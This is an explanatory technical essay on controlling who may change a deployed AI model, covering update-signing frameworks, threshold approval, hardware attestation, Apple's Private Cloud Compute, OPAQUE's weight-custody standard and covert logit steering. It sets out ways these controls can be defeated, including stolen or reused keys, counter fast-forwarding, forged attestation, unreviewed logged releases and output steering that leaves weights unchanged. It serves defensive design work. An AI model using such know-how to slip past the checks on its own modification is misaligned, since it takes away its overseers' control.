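*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) assumes that an attacker will obtain at least one signing key and can also answer a device's requests for updates. It treats the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to stealing the key. In 2008, for example, attackers signed malicious versions of a remote-login program with a key belonging to the software company Red Hat. Red Hat believed that the attackers never obtained the key itself, because it was in custom hardware.

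Their design, The Update Framework, divides authority among four roles:

- **Root** signs the list of keys that belong to each role, and the number of signatures each role needs.
- **Targets** signs the digests and sizes of the files that a device may install.
- **Snapshot**, which the 2010 paper calls "release", signs a list of the current versions of the targets role's files. This stops an attacker from combining files from different releases.
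- **Timestamp** signs a frequent, short-lived statement that identifies the latest snapshot, so a device can tell when someone is withholding updates.

The device checks signatures, version numbers and expiry dates before it accepts a file. In the following table, based on the analysis by Samuel and colleagues, "stolen" means the attacker has enough keys to sign for the role.

| Stolen role | What the attacker can do |
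|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new updates for a limited time |
| Snapshot | Nothing immediately |
| Targets | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide updates and combine files from different releases |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install malicious software |
| Root | Install malicious software, by assigning the attacker's own keys to the other roles |

The protection can be weaker in practice than the table suggests. The timestamp role signs so often that a server has to do it automatically, and some projects automate the snapshot role too. If both keys are on the same server, anyone who breaks into it needs only the targets keys to install malicious software. Samuel and colleagues therefore recommend requiring at least two signatures for each of the root and targets roles, and think a single key is generally enough for each of the others. They also warn that a small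 organisation with many keys will probably store several together, which gives no more protection than a single key.

### Expiry and replacement

Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can hide an update. The timestamp might last a day or two, while the root file can last for years, because using the root keys often would expose them to theft. Expiry dates could also protect a hosted model. If someone blocked the replacement for a flawed model, the operator would find out within a day or two, when the timestamp expired.

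The current specification of The Update Framework also sets out how to replace root keys. The new root file needs enough signatures to satisfy both the old file's rule and its own. If the old file requires two signatures and the new one requires three, at least two old key-holders and three new ones must sign, although a key-holder named in both files counts towards both totals. A device that has missed several root files fetches them in order and checks each against the one before. A specification from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has the same rule but limits each session to 32 new root files.

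This procedure can't help once a thief has enough root keys to meet the threshold. The owner then has to distribute new keys through another channel, and the specification advises assuming that the attacker has installed malware on the affected machines.

The specification also describes a fast-forward attack, which would work against the counter in a modification token. Suppose a thief signs a token with the counter 9,999,999 and the gate accepts it. The gate will then refuse the auditor's next genuine token, number 43, because 43 is lower. In The Update Framework, devices recover by discarding their stored timestamp and snapshot files when the root role replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys. A gate could similarly reset its counter when the approver's key changed. Old tokens would stay unusable because the gate would no longer accept the key that signed them. If the gate required signatures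 from any three of five keys, however, the approvers would have to replace at least three keys before the reset, or an old token might still carry three valid signatures.

### Uptane's two repositories

A modern car contains many small computers that control parts such as the brakes and door locks. Uptane, a standard for updating these computers, adapts the four roles for two separate servers. The Image repository stores the software files and signed information about them, and a supplier can sign for the parts it makes. The Director repository uses an inventory of vehicles to choose which files each car should install, and signs those instructions on demand.

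Uptane's threat model assumes that an attacker may take over either repository, along with any keys stored there, but not both. An attacker who controlled only the Director could choose an unsuitable combination of genuine files, but could not produce the Image repository's signature for a malicious file. In a talk reported by LWN, Justin Cappos, one of the framework's designers, contrasted this with systems that trust whatever the update server sends over a secure connection. Those systems have to keep the private key on that server, where an intruder can use it.

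A company that serves one model to many customers could similarly use one set of keys to approve model versions and another to assign an approved version to each deployment. In cars, however, the manufacturer normally controls both repositories, so the separation protects drivers against stolen signing keys but not against the manufacturer. Uptane's scope also excludes malware inside a properly signed package, just as Samuel and colleagues assume that a project's internal processes are secure, and neither design tests the quality of the software.

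### Splitting approval of a model change

The following design, which has not been deployed, applies these ideas to the insurer in the invented example. The auditor approves the protocol, a testing laboratory reports the results, and the insurer's release manager approves the installation. M′ denotes the new model state.

1. Before training, the auditor signs H(P), the digest of the protocol.
2. After training, the laboratory runs the 1,200 stored cases and signs H(M′), H(P) and the results.
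3. The release manager signs H(M), H(M′), H(P), the scope, the counter and the expiry time.
4. The gate verifies the three signatures and confirms that each key belongs to the right role. It also checks that H(P) is the same in all three statements, that the laboratory and the release manager named the same M′, and that the results meet the protocol's limits.

The gate then runs its usual checks on the current state, scope, counter and expiry time. Under this arrangement, both the procedure and the finished model are approved, and each party signs only what it can check.

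A thief with one of the three keys could do the following:

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's | Approve a protocol with weak tests | Laboratory's results and release manager's signature |
| Laboratory's | Report a pass for a model that failed | Release manager's signature |
| Release manager's | Install a model that passed, including an old one | Nothing for old models, unless the laboratory's results expire |

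Two stolen keys may be enough to install a malicious model, although the design appears to require three. The auditor's signature can be weeks old by the time of the release, so a thief with the laboratory's key and the release manager's key can reuse it, invent passing results and install any model. If the insurer's build server signs releases automatically, an attacker who can submit a model to that server needs only the laboratory's key. One remedy is to require results from two laboratories. Another is for the gate to run the training itself, as in the original example, and accept only the resulting model.

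Someone must also control the root file, which lists the keys for each role. If the insurer alone controlled this file, it could replace the auditor's key with its own. All three parties should therefore have to sign any change to the file. The insurer could still bypass the gate if it runs the servers.

Ready-made software may not support this arrangement. Uptane and The Update Framework both have an extension called multi-role delegation, which requires several roles to sign the same information about a file. Amazon's *tough* (2019), a library for checking updates under the framework, lists that extension as not yet supported. An engineer using the extension would still have to write the checks that link the test results to the protocol and the model.

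### What a threshold is worth

Suppose that five people hold keys, that any three can approve a change, and that an attacker has a 5% chance of obtaining each key, independently of the others. The probability of obtaining at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. That is 43 times lower than the 5% risk with a single key.

A higher threshold reduces the risk further but makes it harder to gather enough signatures. The last column below assumes that each holder has a 10% chance of being unreachable when the operator needs a signature, again independently of the other holders.

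| Rule | Attacker can sign | Operator can't get enough signatures |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 10% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 8% |
| Five of five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Three of five looks like a sensible trade-off given these figures, but both percentages are invented. Samuel and colleagues say that nobody can clearly quantify the risk of a key being compromised.

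It is also optimistic to assume that the keys are compromised independently. If the holders generate their keys with the same faulty software, or keep them in the same password manager, one flaw can expose all five. If there is a 1% chance of this happening, the risk of failure under the three-of-five rule rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, almost all of it from the shared flaw. Samuel and colleagues recommend storing keys on separate systems and using different types of key from different software.

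The calculation does not apply if all five key-holders answer to one executive, who can order them to sign without stealing any keys. The three-of-five rule may even make a bad order easier to carry out. If each employee has a 20% chance of refusing, an order to a single key-holder succeeds 80% of the time, while an order to five holders, of whom only three must comply, succeeds about 94% of the time. Requiring all five signatures would reduce that to 33%, but then an ordinary update would often have to wait for someone who was away.

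These figures again assume that the holders decide independently, although one refusal might encourage others. The executive must also involve at least three people under the three-of-five rule, and any of them might report the order. But a threshold protects against an executive mainly when enough of the holders work for somebody else. If only two of the five work for the operator, the operator needs at least one outside signature for every change.

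The same reasoning applies to xAI's promise, after the May 2025 edit, that employees would not be able to change Grok's prompt without review. In effect, this is a two-person rule for one part of the model state. It should stop an employee acting alone, but it doesn't restrain a manager both people obey. Banerjee and Aarne's recommendation that several parties authorise each new model has the same weakness if they all work for the developer.

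### Auditors, regulators and customers as key-holders

An outside key-holder is useful only if it can check something before signing. With open-source software, for example, it can confirm that the released program matches its source code. *CHAINIAC*, an update system proposed by Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, combines this check, called a verified build, with collective signatures. An auditor usually can't do the same for a language model, because two honest training runs seldom produce identical weights.

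The auditor can still test the finished model and check that the digest in the request matches that model. If the operator keeps the weights secret, the auditor could instead ask for a proof about the update or its test score.

A regulator is better placed to sign protocols than individual updates. It can study a protocol once and set limits on it, as the FDA does with change control plans, but it would need a large technical staff to examine every new adapter. It might also find it awkward to investigate an update it had signed.

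Customers know their own work best, so a hospital could run a new version on its past cases and refuse to sign if the results got worse. This arrangement works well when a model serves a single customer. If a thousand customers share a model, giving each one a veto would block almost every update, while a majority vote could impose an update on a hospital that had found a serious fault in it. Giving each customer a key for its own deployment avoids both problems, but the operator then has to keep old versions running for customers who refuse an update.

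Liability could discourage outsiders from taking part. If a model wrongly rejects thousands of insurance claims, the claimants may ask why the auditor signed. An auditor will therefore want its signature to certify only a narrow statement, such as "four of these 1,200 cases got worse", rather than the model's general safety. Refusing to sign can also be risky, because a key holder that delays a repair may share the blame for harm in the meantime. The parties should agree in a contract what each signature certifies and how quickly each holder must respond.

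The greater danger is that signing becomes routine. An auditor who receives thirty requests a week and finds nothing wrong for a year may stop reading them. By Samuel and colleagues' standard, a key whose holder signs anything is equivalent to a stolen key. If two of the five holders do this, an attacker who can send them requests needs only one of the other three keys. If each of those has a 5% chance of being stolen, the attacker has about a 14% chance of obtaining at least one, nearly three times the risk with a single well-guarded key.

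Sending outside holders fewer requests would help. They could sign protocols and major releases, and leave minor changes within those protocols to the operator's staff. The operator could also occasionally submit an update with a known fault to see who signs it, provided the gate would reject it anyway.

### Urgent repairs

Every additional signature can delay an urgent repair. The safest response is often to return to the previous version, but the restore token described earlier named the faulty state as its starting point, so nobody could sign it in advance. The holders could instead sign a token beforehand that names only the destination, such as "from any state, return to a3f1…", which an engineer on call could use at once.

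If someone stole this token, they could at worst force the model back to a version the holders had already approved. That could still be harmful if the old version had a known flaw, so the token should expire within days. The holders should also withdraw it if the old version fails a new test.

Some repairs require something new, such as a corrected line in a system prompt. The gate could accept two signatures instead of three for such a change, but only for 24 hours. On the earlier figures, a two-of-five rule is about twenty times as likely to fail as a three-of-five rule, so the holders should keep the exception narrow. The protocol must also specify what happens if the third signature doesn't arrive. Automatically restoring the previous state would bring back the original fault, so the gate should switch to an approved fallback or take the service offline.

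The gate should allow only one provisional change at a time. Otherwise, a thief with two keys could renew a malicious change every day without ever needing the third key. The holders should also review how often the operator uses the exception. If 30 of the 40 changes in a quarter went through as emergencies, the operator would in practice have a two-signature system.

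## Public logs and attested hardware: Private Cloud Compute and the Weight Custody Manifest

An operator that runs the gate can still load a different model without asking the people who hold signing keys, however many there are. To catch this, outsiders need evidence of what the operator's servers are running and a way to penalise the operator when that evidence is missing. Attestation provides the evidence as a report on a machine's software, signed by the machine's hardware. Two recent systems withhold something the server needs unless it supplies this evidence. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the user's phone withholds the user's data, and under the Weight Custody Manifest, from the company OPAQUE, a key service withholds the key that decrypts the model.

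### How attestation works

Security engineers use the term "relying party" for whoever has to decide whether to trust a machine, such as a phone or a key service. The exchange usually goes like this:

1. As the machine starts, it hashes each program before running it, and the chip stores the digests in registers that later software can't rewrite.
2. The relying party sends a nonce as a challenge, so that the machine can't answer with an old report.
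3. The chip signs a report containing the digests, the nonce and a public key whose private half stays inside the machine. A certificate from the chip maker shows that the report came from a genuine chip.
4. The relying party checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, then compares the digests with the ones it accepts. If they match, it encrypts its data to the public key in the report. Otherwise it sends nothing.

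Apple devices can produce such a report for an employer's management system. Apple says the parts these devices hash at startup include the firmware and operating system.

The public key in the report protects data against a relay attack. A server running unapproved software could forward the challenge to a machine running approved software and return that machine's genuine report. But the relying party would then encrypt its data to the approved machine's key, so the server couldn't read it.

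For a hosted model, the attestation report has to cover many pieces of software. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, lists the firmware, the operating system kernel, the program that runs the model, and the graphics processor's firmware and driver. The report also has to show that debugging is off, because a debugger could alter an approved program while it runs.

Measurement at startup is of little use if the operator's staff can rewrite the memory afterwards. Confidential-computing chips are meant to prevent this. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open design for private AI services, explains that the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys it manages itself, so an administrator of the host computer sees only encrypted data. NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor extends this protection to the model's calculations. In a prototype with an 8-billion-parameter model,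 the design's own steps added less than 10% to the graphics processor's computing time per request, not counting overhead from the secure hardware.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Some requests on an iPhone need a larger model than the phone can run. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle them on its servers without letting its own staff see the data. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a user's device encrypts each request only to servers whose attested software matches a release in a public transparency log.

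Every program on a server must still be on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running. Apple also left out the remote shell, the usual tool for logging in to a server and changing things. Signatures alone would let Apple approve any software without telling anyone, as it could with the iPhone in 2016, but the log makes its approvals public.

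A transparency log of this kind is a Merkle tree of entries, like Sigstore's log of model signatures. In a log of 1,048,576 releases, 20 digests are enough to prove that a given release is present. The phone combines them with the release's own digest and checks that the result equals the log's root. A similar proof shows that a newer root still includes every older entry, so the log's owner can't delete one without being detected. The owner could still show one version of the log to the public and another to a chosen user. Devices or outside monitors have to compare the roots they receive to detect this.

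### Whether the log covers weights and adapters

Apple promises to log the measurements of all code on these servers. For the models, it says only that "all code and model assets" have the same integrity protection as the sealed system volume. This should stop someone from tampering with a weight file on a server, but it does not commit Apple to logging new weights.

Some of the system's behaviour can apparently change between releases. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) tracks edits to Apple's security guide, and its captured contents list includes a chapter on settings and "cloud-distributed assets" that manage a server's behaviour while it is running. It is unclear from the list whether those assets include weights. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out that the log makes it hard to replace a release silently but doesn't prove how every approved program, setting, model or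 "codeless asset" treats a user's data. A weight file contains data but no program, so it seems to count as a codeless asset.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found that each request specifies a model and an adapter. They chose the model "instruct_server_v1.base". Unlike a digest, a name like this can stay the same when the weights change.

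They also checked whether the model had changed during their tests, which ran from December 2025 to early March 2026, by repeating selected questions. The results were the same. This is reasonable evidence that the model hadn't changed, but it comes from the model's behaviour, not from the log. An outsider shouldn't assume that a new adapter would produce a log entry.

### What researchers can inspect

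According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders can download the programs in each release, check the log's consistency, start a release in a virtual machine on a Mac, and modify or debug it. They can run the release only with demonstration models, so they can test how the software handles data but not how the production model answers. Apple offers up to $100,000 to anyone who gets a server to run unattested code, and up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes full control.

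Apple may also publish the programs after the log entry, within 90 days or when the related software updates come out, whichever is sooner. Until then, researchers can see that a release exists but can't examine it.

Apple has released source code for some security-critical components, but its builds are not reproducible, so nobody outside the company can compile the code and confirm that the result has the digest in the log. Researchers instead have to work from the compiled programs, which are much harder to read.

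Dittmar and colleagues found a case where this matters. Each device presents a credential to show that it may use the service, and Apple's published source code includes a check of the credential's signature. When they overwrote the signature with zeros, the servers still accepted the credential, so the check seems to be switched off. This didn't open the service to everyone, because they still needed a second, valid credential, and it had nothing to do with attestation. But if a setting turned the check off, a researcher who had read the approved code would have wrongly concluded that the servers checked the signature. Dittmar and colleagues say that Apple acknowledged their reports and clarified its documentation, but left the checks as they were.

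### Secret changes and published ones

Suppose a court ordered Apple to sign server software that stores one suspect's requests. Apple could sign it, but the suspect's phone would not send anything to a server running that software until the release was in the public log. The entry would be permanent, and anyone could ask what the release was for.

Besides making secret changes detectable, the design makes it hard for Apple to aim altered software at one person. Requests pass through an independent relay that hides the user's internet address, and the system that assigns them to servers has no information about who sent them. Apple would have to run the altered software on many servers and wait for that person's requests to reach one, which would expose many other users.

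The log doesn't stop a harmful change that Apple publishes openly. In the check that Apple describes, the phone confirms only that a release is in the log, not that anyone has examined it, so a harmful release could serve users for up to 90 days before outsiders had a chance to study it. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, a write-up of a talk by the security engineer Jonathan Mortensen, warns that "a published binary is not automatically a trusted binary". Its sample code accepts a program only if the program's digest is both in the log and on a list of reviewed programs.

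A phone with a stricter policy might require signatures from two independent reviewers, or wait 14 days after the programs become public. Either rule would delay security repairs, so the reviewers would need a faster procedure for those. The phone also needs a rule about old releases, because a release with a known flaw stays in an append-only log forever.

Even the weaker rule restrains the key-holder more than publication alone, because the service can't operate unless releases are published. If Apple stopped logging its releases, users' devices would send no data to the new ones. By contrast, xAI published Grok's prompts on GitHub, and when the updates stopped, Grok kept running as before.

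### The move to Google's servers in 2026

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would run on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides what software runs there, and its devices trust only software it has approved, so the signing key remains with Apple.

The hardware evidence has changed more. In the original system, Apple designs the chips and runs the authority that certifies them. *OpenPcc* criticises this because the company that runs the service also vouches for it. Apple says that on Google's servers, the attestation of any component that could leak user data relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is a chip or key that everyone has to trust without further evidence. Anyone faking the software report would then have to defeat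 both. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware. These measures answer part of the criticism, but only for the servers in Google Cloud.

Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview and promised to publish more technical details later in the year. It revised its security guide on 7 July, but the contents list still describes custom-built server hardware. Outsiders therefore had less information about the Google servers than about Apple's own.

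### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's system addresses a different conflict, between an AI developer who wants to license a confidential model and a customer who insists on running the model on their own machines. Without such a system, the developer has only a contract to rely on once the customer has the weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* quotes Imran Siddique of OPAQUE saying that the standard "protects the model from the customer".

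OPAQUE released the standard as a preview in September 2026, with a software kit and a set of tests. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by Siddique, describes how the standard works. Siddique is writing about his own company's product, so his account warrants the same caution as any vendor's.

1. The developer writes a manifest that identifies the encrypted weights, the measurements of the serving software that may use them, and the hardware evidence required. The developer and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it.
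2. The customer's server asks the key service, called the broker, for the decryption key and receives a single-use challenge.
3. The server returns an attestation report that covers the challenge, its software and a temporary public key. The manifest may also demand a report from the graphics processor.
4. The broker compares the report with a manifest it already holds. If they match, it encrypts the model's key to the temporary public key. If they don't, it sends no key.
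5. The server has to renew its permission at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

The broker must already hold the manifest because a customer could otherwise write a lenient one and sign it with keys of its own.

Approved software may still have faults. Siddique gives the example of an approved program that includes a function for exporting the weights. Attestation would confirm that the approved program was running, but the program could still export the weights.

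### The 91 checks and the synthetic evidence

In Siddique's demonstration, the broker releases a key to a server that reports the approved measurement and refuses one that reports a different measurement. However, the demonstration uses no secure hardware. A program generates both simulated reports, the key is a placeholder, and the broker and server run in one ordinary Python process. The demonstration shows that the software compares the measurements correctly, but it doesn't test whether a customer could access the weights.

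The test suite has the same limit, since it uses invented certificates and leaves out the cryptographic verification of graphics processors. Its 91 checks, in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10, cover the manifest's signatures, the release of keys, the renewal of permission, and the records that link a derived model to its original. All 91 pass, but Siddique calls the run a "reference self-test, not independent certification".

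According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, namely an NVIDIA H100 and confidential servers from AMD and Intel in the Azure and Google clouds. A developer who wants confirmation has to run a separate test on the machine they plan to use.

The company also claims that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. If so, outsiders can connect the kit's source code to the program a chip measures, which they can't do with Apple's software. They could do this for the whole system only if independent builds of the customer's serving software also matched.

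### Steering a model without changing its weights

Both systems identify software and model files. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, explains why an operator can change a model's answers without touching the weights or the prompt. At each step, a language model gives every possible next word fragment a score, called a logit, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities. The operator can adjust the scores in between:

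z′(w) = z(w) + λs(w)

Here z(w) is the model's score for fragment w, s(w) measures how strongly the operator favours w, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment.

Suppose the insurer's model is completing "your claim is" and scores "covered" and "excluded" equally, so that each has a probability of 50% if the other words are negligible. Adding 1.1 to the score for "excluded" roughly triples its odds and raises its probability to 75%. The weights still match the approved digest, and a user who extracted the system prompt would find nothing unusual.

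Camargo proves that an operator can produce any set of word probabilities this way, provided that the model already gave some chance to every word that needs one. To turn the model's probabilities P into a target Q, the operator adds log(Q/P) to each word's score. A differently trained model could produce Q without any adjustment, so someone who sees only the answers can notice a change but can't tell whether the weights or the serving software caused it.

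As a remedy, Camargo proposes an attestation that also covers the serving policies, and suggests a manifest for each deployment. The attestation and the manifest don't cover all the same items, and an auditor would want everything in both.

| Component | Camargo's attestation | Camargo's manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Adjustments to scores | Yes | Yes |
| Changes to the network's internal activity | Yes | Yes |
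| Sampling settings | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Not listed | Yes |
| Retrieval of outside documents | Not listed | Yes |
| Serving code | Yes | Not listed |
| Time | Yes | Not listed |

The attestation should also cover the filters that block or rewrite finished answers, which Camargo counts as serving policies, and include the relying party's nonce.

Hashing a policy doesn't help if the policy reads its instructions from somewhere else. If a scoring program fetched a list of favoured companies from another server every morning, its digest would stay the same while its effect changed daily. The operator would have to include that list in the measured state or log each new version. Camargo similarly wants operators to sign every policy change and record it in a log that reveals tampering. The digests wouldn't expose the policies to the public, but an authorised auditor could compare them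 with the declared policies and judge whether those policies were fair.

Camargo presents all this as a technical possibility and offers no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its model in this way.

### From access to permission to change

The Weight Custody Manifest controls who can decrypt a model. If the approved serving software also lets the customer attach an adapter or edit the prompt, the customer can do either without asking anyone. To control changes as well, the broker would need evidence of four things:

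- the gate's own code and the approver's public key, so that the customer can't replace either
- the full model state in memory, including adapters, the prompt and the policies on Camargo's lists
- the highest token counter that the gate has accepted
- the absence of any other route in the serving software for changing the model

The broker could then check for changes at each renewal. The server would report its current digest and any tokens it had used since the previous renewal. If the digest had changed and no valid token accounted for the change, the broker would refuse to renew, and the approved software would have to wipe the key. With hourly renewals, a model changed without authorisation could run for up to an hour. When a token approved a procedure, the broker couldn't know the new digest beforehand and would have to rely on the one the attested gate reported.

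*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes software that hashes the base weights and the adapter together when it starts. A later attestation links the model, the inputs and the system prompt to each answer. The software uses the startup digest for every answer, which works while the weights stay fixed, but a server that accepts updates would have to hash the weights again after each change.

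Withholding a key works only against an operator that doesn't already have the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the model owner, the data owner and the service provider. OPAQUE's system protects the model owner from the provider. With most hosted models, the same company owns and runs the model, so it has an unencrypted copy and can ignore any broker. The customer then has to be the relying party, as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. A hospital's software, for example, could refuse to send patient records unless valid tokens and log entries accounted for the model state shown in the server's attestation.

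### Physical attacks, chip makers and unread logs

Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential-computing chips, and Unmitigated Risk (2026), a security commentator's blog, says the technology's list of known vulnerabilities grows every year. Physical attacks matter more for a modification gate than for many other uses, because the operator is one of the parties the gate must guard against and keeps the machines in its own building. Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge a report that describes the approved software while running something else, and the relying party can't tell the difference. Apple tries to reduce this risk by photographing components in detail, fitting a tamper switch to each server, and having an outside observer monitor its checks when servers arrive.

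The chip maker's keys are a further risk. If a maker certified a false key, whether by mistake or under a court order, whoever held that key could forge reports that every relying party would accept. Further attestation can't remove this risk, because nothing above a root of trust can certify it. Requiring reports from two makers helps for the same reason that requiring two signatures does, provided that no single court can compel both makers and no single flaw affects both.

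Users' devices automatically perform the basic check against Apple's log. Users can also view a record of the servers' software on their devices, though probably few do. The deterrent depends on a small number of researchers who download new releases and analyse them. If they stopped, every release would still be in the log and users' devices would still accept it.

Apple also writes the phone software that checks the log. As the 2016 case showed, it can sign an operating system that works on only one iPhone. A court could therefore order Apple to prepare a version for the suspect's phone that skips the check, rather than order a change to the servers. If the suspect installed it, the phone would send its data to an unlogged server, and the public log would not record the change.
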